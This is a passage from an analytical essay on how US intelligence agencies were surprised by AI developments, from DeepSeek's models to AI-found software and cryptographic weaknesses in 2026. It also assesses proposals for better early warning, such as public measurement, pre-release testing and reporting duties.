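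DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the slow exchange of data between their H800 chips. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage that traffic and did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to move and multiply. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that this kind of tailoring had become less common while chips kept getting cheaper and faster.

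Their point about imagination is well supported, but their point about contact needs a qualification. OpenAI was in contact with the National Security Council and was also stunned by DeepSeek. Talking to the best American laboratory did not help, because its people were watching other American laboratories. More useful contacts would have been people who ran DeepSeek's models, or who followed the Chinese chip market for a living.

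The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article for intelligence professionals, argues that the agencies were surprised because they still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional threats and too little to foreign technology with no direct military use. DeepSeek was a commercial company owned by a hedge fund. The article also says that an analyst who wants to call an expert at an American company must first clear a set of reviews, because the agencies treat the call as foreign intelligence collection.

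Some of the article's evidence only weakly supports its conclusion. It lists public signs that might have alerted an analyst, including a flattering Chinese press profile from 2023, a 1,950-square-metre office, and Hangzhou's vouchers for computing time, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. But hundreds of Chinese start-ups had offices and good press, and Hangzhou is also home to the e-commerce giant Alibaba, so these signs did not single out DeepSeek. Wohlstetter would have said they were recognizable as signals only in hindsight. DeepSeek's technical reports were far better evidence, because they included scores on the same tests American companies used.

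Some Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024. If the reports are accurate, people inside the government had already seen the product, much as one part of the intelligence community had seen a machine write prose in 2019. The article's inference that nobody issued a warning as a result is probably right, though the files that could confirm it are classified.

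In an article for Fox News, Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Amy Zegart attribute the gap to the agencies' focus on foreign countries. Because they collect intelligence abroad, they have never become good at comparing American technology with everyone else's. An analyst who reads that a Chinese model scored 52.5 per cent on a mathematics contest cannot tell how significant that is unless she also knows what OpenAI's model scored. Rice and Zegart call DeepSeek a "near-miss", a surprise that is unlikely to give China a lasting advantage.

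#### The case that it was no surprise

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had written about DeepSeek several times before January 2025. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the fullest argument that DeepSeek's progress was no surprise. He argued that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to twelve months earlier, and that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, a model that had cost $30 million at that time would cost between $7.5 million and $11 million by the end of 2024. DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, which Amodei considered somewhat weaker than Sonnet.

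Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since he competes with DeepSeek and the essay argued for stricter export controls. But the arithmetic holds up, and it supports the officials' bet on compute. V3 needed ten times GPT-3's compute and thousands of Nvidia chips. Liang said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Amodei did find one thing new, which was that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese. Mulligan, who was stunned, picked out the same fact, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The trend in costs indicated roughly when such a model would come and what it would cost, and DeepSeek's own publications showed that it was in a position to build one. To foresee DeepSeek's model, someone had to combine the two.

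Washington's surprise at DeepSeek is much harder to excuse than the surprise at ChatGPT, whose skills were hard to predict and whose maker was American. DeepSeek was based in the foreign country Washington watched most closely, it had released a preview two months ahead, and its scores had climbed step by step in public for over a year.

### The offices that were supposed to look ahead

Two small American offices were responsible for long-term thinking. Both were still open when R1 came out, so their later closure cannot have caused the surprise. They may not have been able to prevent it either, since they looked decades ahead and DeepSeek's progress happened over months.

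The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared the military prospects of the United States and its rivals, looking 20 or 30 years ahead. Andrew Marshall ran it until January 2015. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, defends its record in an article for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. He writes that it repeatedly produced contrarian analysis that changed American strategy, with about a dozen staff and some $20 million a year for research.

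On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, reassigned its staff and cancelled its research contracts. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he also wanted a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. That October The Washington Post reported that he had restored it in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget. Its status is still unclear, because a Department of Defense (2026) list of key officials, dated August, puts Net Assessment among "Former and Disestablished Positions". The Post's report and the list could both be right if the office survives without a director of the old rank.

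The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which Casimir Yost once ran, wrote *Global Trends*, a public report published every four years on the world about two decades ahead. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the group. In a fact sheet, her office said that the group had neglected its purpose and that its draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards to push a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told The New York Times that the group was abolished because the report's treatment of climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels. The draft is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

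The fact sheet also says that Gabbard directed IARPA, which had paid for the forecasting tournaments and the Babel programme, to invest in solutions to "near-term gaps and problems" instead of long-term concepts that might not suit the agencies' missions. This may matter more for technology, because it makes mission framing, previously a habit, an instruction. There is a case for the directive, since a research agency can waste a great deal on ideas nobody uses, but in 2019 a large model that predicted the next word would have been a long-term concept of uncertain relevance.

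ODNI said the reorganisation would shrink it by nearly half, but the staff numbers in Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) show a cut of about a third, from nearly 2,000 in February to a planned 1,300. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and in July the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a third round of cuts without giving a number (The Straits Times' *US acting spy chief announces new round of staff reductions* (2026)).

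The National Intelligence Council still exists but has less to work on. Two officials told Reuters that the CIA had stopped writing joint assessments with it after a long quarrel between the CIA and Gabbard's office. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. Current and former officials also said that some analysts now avoid conclusions that contradict the White House's views because they fear retaliation (Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, November 2026). They did not say which subjects the analysts avoid. Some former officials from both parties are now at the Hoover Institution, planning how to rebuild the intelligence community under the next administration.

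## 2026: AI companies bring the NSA news about its own field

Monitoring foreign companies like DeepSeek is part of the intelligence agencies' job, but in 2026 the NSA got news from American companies about its own specialties, breaking into computers and judging whether encryption is secure. This time the companies told the agency before they told the public.

### Mythos

In early April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company declined to sell it openly. It gave a preview version to about 40 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had tools as good. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* collects some early results. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, dealt with more than 400 security bugs in April alone. Cloudflare,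 whose network carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. After about two months, some 50 companies had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, and a count of flaws does not show how many an attacker could have used. But the companies were searching their own products, which their engineers had already been checking for years.

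The NSA also got Mythos, even though its parent, the Department of Defense, had moved in February to cut ties with Anthropic and make its suppliers do the same. In a contract dispute, the department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense officials then called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and argued in court that using its tools endangered the country.

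During that case, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced only 12 of the 40 organisations, and one of Axios' two sources said the NSA was among the rest. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model. The British agencies had said they could use it through the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What Senator Warner said

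On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's force for computer warfare. The Economist quoted Warner, and within days people on social media were reporting that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

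SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that an American official told the Associated Press on 23 June that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a test together under Project Glasswing. Nobody had broken in from outside. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a mistake in a system, such as a program that fails to check who is asking for a file. An intruder still has to build a working attack on it and get close enough to use it, which is hard when the network has no connection to the internet.

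Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, also thought the quotation should not be read literally. He believed the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats (Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*).

Both accounts are open to doubt. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, so he had a reason to pick the most striking account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), the narrower account comes from a single anonymous official, and officials have reasons to play down security flaws in secret networks. The NSA declined to comment.

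Even the narrower account was serious news for the agency that writes the security rules for those networks. Erik Dahl's work on surprise attacks suggests that officials would believe this kind of warning, because it was a measured result on their own systems. The test took place on a live network, so it didn't depend on forecasters, who had badly underestimated how quickly models would learn to hack.

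### The June directive

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework in which developers may submit their most advanced models for national-security checks for up to a month before release.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos for the public, on 9 June. Three days later the administration ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. According to Straight Arrow, this was the first time the government had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to hardware, and lawyers dispute the legal basis. Anthropic objected that the government's security concern did not justify the order, but complied by switching both models off for all its customers.

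The shutdown applied to every customer, so it presumably affected the NSA too, if the agency had moved to Mythos 5 by then. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow. On 22 June the agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI. By then the American order had barred the other four countries from using Mythos.

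More than 100 security specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", and that many of the specialists already used other models for the same work. If they were right, the order took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers a comparable one. The block was temporary, and by August the NSA was asking for access to every AI model.

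The order's drafters understood the technology and took the model's abilities very seriously, perhaps more so than the specialists who signed the letter. But no one seems to have made sure that the bodies best placed to study the threat could keep studying it.

### What it means to weaken a code

The second piece of news was about mathematics. Public-key cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo, such as multiplying two primes in RSA. The other common kind, elliptic-curve cryptography, uses a rule for adding points on a curve. The user picks a secret number k, adds a public starting point to itself k times and publishes the result. Repeated doubling makes this fast even when k has almost eighty digits, but nobody has published a fast way to recover k from the result.

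Cryptographers have no proof that these problems are hard. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) explains that cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. But people made those attempts, so their failure is weaker evidence that the problems are hard for a machine that has begun to solve famous problems people could not.

A cryptographer could use the phrase "a weakness in the underlying mathematics" for shortcuts with very different effects. On a 256-bit curve, a common size, the best published method for finding k takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A billion computers that each do a billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. A shortcut that made the work a thousand times smaller would be a real discovery, but the same computers would still need ten billion years. A shortcut that halved the exponent, reducing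 the work to 2⁶⁴ steps, would let them finish in under twenty seconds.

Cryptographers already expected to replace these systems, for a different reason. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could factor numbers and solve the elliptic-curve problem quickly. NIST therefore ran a long public search for substitutes and published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to do something like find the grid point closest to a given spot, and no one knows a fast way to do that, even with a quantum computer.

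### The seeds of the curves

In October Anthropic solved a small mystery about the NSA. Whoever sets a standard elliptic curve chooses its coefficients, and a designer who knew of some rare weak type of curve might choose one on purpose. For the curves in an American standard of 2000, the designers derived the coefficients by scrambling a starting number, called a seed, with a one-way function, so nobody could simply write down the curve they wanted. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected a backdoor, because in principle the agency could have tried vast numbers of seeds until one produced a weak curve.

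On 16 October, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had worked out where the curves' seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. A long search for a weak curve would not have produced seeds like these, so the theory that the curves contain a backdoor became much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Earlier searchers had gone wrong by following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

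The finding cleared the NSA of an old suspicion and did not break any cryptographic system. It required a guess about how programmers worked in the 1990s, not new mathematics. It matters here because a company knew something about the NSA's own work that the agency had either forgotten or never cared to share. Before then, when the NSA and outsiders surprised each other with news about codes, the news had seldom been so friendly.

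### A threat with the wrong name

In June President Trump had signed a second order, Executive Order 14412, to speed up the government's move to post-quantum cryptography. Reporters disagree about its deadlines. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved the completion date from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026) write in *Feds* that 2035 remained the final date and that the most valuable systems had to switch to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. The White House's instructions to agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), set a goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible by 31 December 2030.

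All this concerned quantum computers. On 30 September the NSA announced new measures to protect national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, from "the emerging threats posed by quantum computing". The announcement's opening did not mention AI.

If *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) is right, the agency had a more urgent reason to hurry by then. The administration and the leading laboratories had been talking privately since the summer. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

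The people who wrote the September announcement may not have known about the reports, or may not have believed them. More likely, the agency left AI out on purpose, because mentioning it would have shown every rival laboratory where to look.

### The first week of December

On 30 November Anthropic published research in which its model had found a theoretical attack that weakened the lattice mathematics behind the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company had first shown the work to the government and to outside cryptographers. In a passage that ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reproduces, the cryptographers wrote that the attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best known attacks, which are already infeasible. Anthropic agreed that the results had no practical consequences. It took them as a "limited signal" that someone might later find real weaknesses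 in structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys shorter but might also help an attacker.

Two days later the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. The statement used the administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence".

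In a separate notice, the NSA told those who own, run or supply national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms at once. They were to list every public-key algorithm they use, set priorities for equipment that cannot be updated, and move web connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures them. An existing rule required every new purchase for these systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, 30 days after the notice, and many suppliers were presumably still working towards that deadline. The agency added that adversaries were already storing encrypted traffic to read later. A message that must stay secret for twenty years is therefore at risk if someone finds a way to decrypt it within ten.

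The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the companies had received a briefing and wrote that "it's a big deal". When people pressed him on which systems to worry about, he named RSA and elliptic curves.

Anthropic's lattice paper had appeared that Monday, so many readers assumed that the government meant that paper. On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI corrected them in a joint statement. In recent months, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's new standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

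| Made public | Finding | What it concerns | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | The origin of the NSA's curve seeds | A standard adopted in 2000 | Nothing, and it made a backdoor less likely |
| 30 November | A theoretical attack on structured lattices | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new standards | Nothing in practice, since the attack is slower than known ones |
| 2 and 5 December | Weaknesses found separately by Anthropic and OpenAI | Some cryptography now in use, which nobody has named | Nothing yet, according to the companies and the government |

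The third row has the most unanswered questions. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards, or disclosed whether the discoveries only weaken the assumptions behind those standards or defeat them completely. The silence led to wild guesses online, including that banks had only days or weeks left.

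In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. But it suggests that larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may do as a stopgap. The agency would be unlikely to suggest this if it thought someone could soon break RSA at any key size. So the weaknesses probably either do not affect RSA or can be resisted with a longer key. This is only an inference, and a longer key may have been the best advice available for old equipment that cannot run the new algorithms.

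The companies' actions on their own systems are a better guide to how worried they were. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. The general federal target was more than three years later.

### A request to pause

VandeHei's article of 6 December gave details that the official statements had left out. He wrote that the companies' reports had "spooked" the NSA and that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work. He could not establish whether all of them did. The laboratories handle their own security, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results and use them to break encryption. VandeHei also wrote that the companies' reports had pushed the NSA to publish its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

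Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed reports of a request to pause. VandeHei did not name his sources. The companies' statement of 5 December gives him some support, because it ends by defending this kind of research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Companies seldom argue in public against something nobody has proposed, but commentators had also been calling for restrictions by then, so the passage may have been aimed at them.

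If there was a request, it has a precedent in the NSA's voluntary scheme for reviewing academics' papers before publication. The companies of 2026 did more than the NSA asked of academics under that scheme. They reported early, consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also tightened the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that these would not help anyone build new attacks on common codes. If the agency had disagreed with a company, however, holding back a paper, as a professor could in 1978, might not have been enough, because the company's model might find the same weakness again for anyone who prompted it well.

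VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret system of regulation. Vetting under the June order is officially voluntary, but his account could still be true if companies that depend on the government's goodwill think it unwise to refuse. He gives no names or dates that would let anyone check.

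In October, during these talks, the administration also created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. VandeHei, who calls it a task force, thinks that the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. This is a plausible guess. The choice also gave a new responsibility to an office that had lost its long-range forecasting group and about a third of its staff the year before. In December, Clayton said that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential.

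### How the agency did this time

Compared with the earlier episodes, the NSA did well on the questions where it had usually failed. Its leaders believed the warning. Rudd told a senator the result of the Mythos test, and the agency published an advisory within months of hearing from the companies. The companies had a result to show, and their reports were about codes, in terms the agency's mathematicians have used throughout their careers. Absorptive capacity helped here, because the same staff who had reason to see GPT-3 as a middling translator could see without help what a shortcut in a hard problem would mean.

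They were also lucky to have a remedy at hand, because other people had worried for years about quantum computers, which may still be a long way off. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, so they also protect against the weaknesses that the companies found. This protection did not depend on anyone predicting in 2016 that language models would become good at number theory. But the lattice paper of 30 November was a first small sign that AI might weaken these standards too.

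It is harder to say whether the agency could have seen the evidence itself. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", and the NSA employs many people to look for such things. It may already have known of some of them, and there is a precedent for that. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that his company's designers had known in 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers and had kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA. University researchers published the method only around 1990. The reported alarm does not show that the NSA was ignorant, because an agency that had kept a weakness secret would be just as alarmed to hear that two companies had found it.

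Still, the NSA was probably surprised by the speed. The companies had not expected to get so far so soon, and the agency had based its public timetable on quantum computers. It had used Mythos since the spring, so it could have used the model on codes as well as software. If it did so with an equally capable model, it might have found what the companies found. But the discoveries came from unreleased models, which an outside body can test only when a company allows it. The companies also have large numbers of chips, which matter for finding out how much can be achieved with enough compute.

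The agency's trouble came mostly at the last stage, when it had limited power to act. It belongs to a department that was trying to drive one of the two companies out of government. An administration order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for every customer, presumably including the agency. When the agency wanted the companies to stop, it could apparently only ask. It fully controls only the purchasing rules, which cover national security systems and their suppliers, while the codes in question protect everyone's bank accounts.

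The NSA probably had three to six months of valuable notice between the first reports and the public warning, whereas in 2022 it seems to have had none. The companies will not publish exact dates, so outsiders cannot be more precise. The agency had this notice because two or three American firms decided to tell it, and they pointed out in their statement of 5 December that "American labs are not the only research labs". A laboratory in China that found the same weakness would have no reason to report it to the NSA.

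## What would improve early warning

The NSA heard about the weaknesses in encryption in 2026 because American companies chose to tell it, but an agency cannot rely on companies to volunteer such information. Reformers have proposed more dependable ways to get notice. The fair test of each is which past surprise it would have revealed sooner and how well it has worked where someone has tried it.

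### Public measurement

The least expensive remedy would be for governments to hire their own people to measure what AI systems can do, often enough to notice changes, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Governments already track inflation and road traffic this way. To follow AI, they mostly convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard. They cited the scaling laws as a sign that some progress was predictable. They also wanted much of the work done inside government, because other officials could then consult the staff who did it.

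Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a system new products would "negatively surprise policymakers" and lawmakers would react in a hurry. ChatGPT came out fifteen months later. In June 2026, a hasty order meant to keep Anthropic's models from foreigners also cut off Britain's testers. Whittlestone and Clark also expected private interests to fill the gap with self-serving measurements. That has happened only partly, since companies still announce many of the headline scores themselves but nonprofits such as Epoch AI and METR do much of the measuring.

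Measurements of AI need to be repeated because they go out of date quickly. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent. An official who checked only then would have concluded that agents could not do paid work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which means the best score had doubled about four times in thirteen months. Anthropic's table gives about 21 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so about half of the latest score came from a single model, and even a yearly check can miss most of a change.

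Regular measurement would have helped most with DeepSeek. Its models were free to download, but someone needed to run them beside American models on the same tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published such a comparison in September 2025, eight months after the shock. Measurement would also have shortened the ChatGPT surprise, because GPT-3 was on sale for a year beforehand. It would not have helped with the encryption surprise in 2026, because the models that found the weaknesses were not for sale, and Whittlestone and Clark deliberately limited their measurement proposal to what an ordinary customer can buy.

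Benchmarks also often fail to capture important abilities, as conceded in *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI. Developers can train on a published test, deliberately or by accident. NIST's new evaluation platform addresses this second problem by using data that only NIST has, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. But the platform grades models only in select areas, and the state missed the language model by scoring language technology one task at a time for thirty years. A monitoring office needs some tests that aren't tied to any department's mission.

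### Access before release

Outside testers were using GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. One government employee among them could have told the agencies more about what was coming in 2023 than anyone there seems to have known.

The US government now tests AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the testers see abilities that customers would not. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

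The center had several setbacks over the following six months. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews, which cites Reuters (*美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數*, 2026). By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The White House had also asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). One partner, the company Scale AI, still publishes. In October it released DualChem,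 a benchmark for chemistry risks and the first to come out of its partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the leading role to the NSA. The agency's director uses a classified benchmark and consults others to decide when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

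The White House finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. It would not tell Rozen which metrics it would use (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement to produce them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

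Keeping the test secret makes sense, because developers could train for a published one and criminals could learn from it. Its narrowness is more worrying. The trigger is skill at cyberattacks, which Mythos would have met, but a model that is ordinary at hacking and remarkable at number theory might never qualify unless the secret test includes codebreaking. Thirty days is also short compared with the three to six months of notice that the companies' voluntary reports probably gave the NSA.

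All this access depends on goodwill, which can disappear quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos in June and faced a second interruption in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until it was sure that American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). By 11 October the administration had changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had done nothing to cause either the request or its reversal.

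### Assessors inside the companies

A tester who gets a finished model for a month learns little about the next one. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR roughly the same access as its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

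METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Officials can use that estimate directly, because an ability that the old trend put two years away may now be one year away. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which is a strong reason not to rely on companies' reports about themselves. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

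An assessor at OpenAI in 2022 would have seen GPT-4 and the preparations for ChatGPT, but assessors in American laboratories would not have helped with DeepSeek. A redaction clause is meant to cover findings like the weaknesses in encryption, so the government would still have heard about those from the companies. The arrangement is also weaker than bank supervision, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and METR's six assessors are there by invitation. A government could ask to place its own assessors on the same terms, and would probably learn more from a year of that than from any number of briefings.

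### Duties to report

*The Closing Window* argues for requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for protecting employees who speak up. Otherwise, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model "without government officials even knowing it existed".

Some reporting duties are already law. A California act of September 2025 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations in training a model, and to report serious incidents.

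Federal law lags behind. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times, but such an announcement is weaker than a statute.

These rules would have missed most of the surprises in this history. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, so DeepSeek could have followed both rules without reporting it. GPT-3 took about a tenth as many. GPT-4 probably passed the European threshold, so under today's rules officials in Brussels might have heard of it before ChatGPT came out. Thresholds that rise with the frontier will keep missing competitors who get the same results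 with less computation, which is what shocked Washington in 2025.

The definition of an incident is another gap. California's law mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a model's discovery of a weakness in a cipher would probably not count. The risk summaries might mention the discovery, but they would go to an office that mainly handles emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires, and its staff would have to decide to alert the NSA.

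### Forecasts that someone scores

Forecasters have repeatedly been too cautious about AI, but making more forecasts would still help governments because they could check their expectations against results. An office that had written down its expectations in 2021 would have learned in July 2022, from the results of Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, that they were probably too low. ChatGPT came out five months later.

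The choice of scoring rule matters because the usual one, the Brier score, gives nearly the same result to a forecaster who rules out a rare event and one who gives it a small chance. It averages (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The Foreign Office researcher who predicted peace every year from 1903 to 1950 would have scored 2/47, or 0.043, which looks excellent. A colleague who gave war a 4 per cent chance every year would have scored 0.041, which is hardly any better.

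A logarithmic score distinguishes the two forecasters. It averages −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a lower score is better. The colleague scores 0.18, while the man who was certain of peace gets an infinitely bad score the first time he is wrong. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad were penalised 3.8 on that question, against 2.5 for the subject experts, who gave it 8.6 per cent. A warning office should use the logarithmic score because its job is to warn of rare events.

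American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market through most of the 2010s, and Britain opened an internal forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Neither government has published a track record on AI that outsiders could check. Forecasts also work best about a year ahead, which is enough time to plan a budget but not to train a workforce.

### Using models and building small ones

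After ChatGPT's release, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded when his AI commission closed, urged U.S. intelligence agencies to start using language models at once and to deploy them widely within two years. SCSP's *Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Intelligence Community* recommended that agencies buy a leading company's model and adapt it with their own data, rather than build a frontier model or merely rent one. It also warned that, under strict privacy rules, an adversary could add Americans' private details to public text so that no agency could lawfully use a model trained on it.

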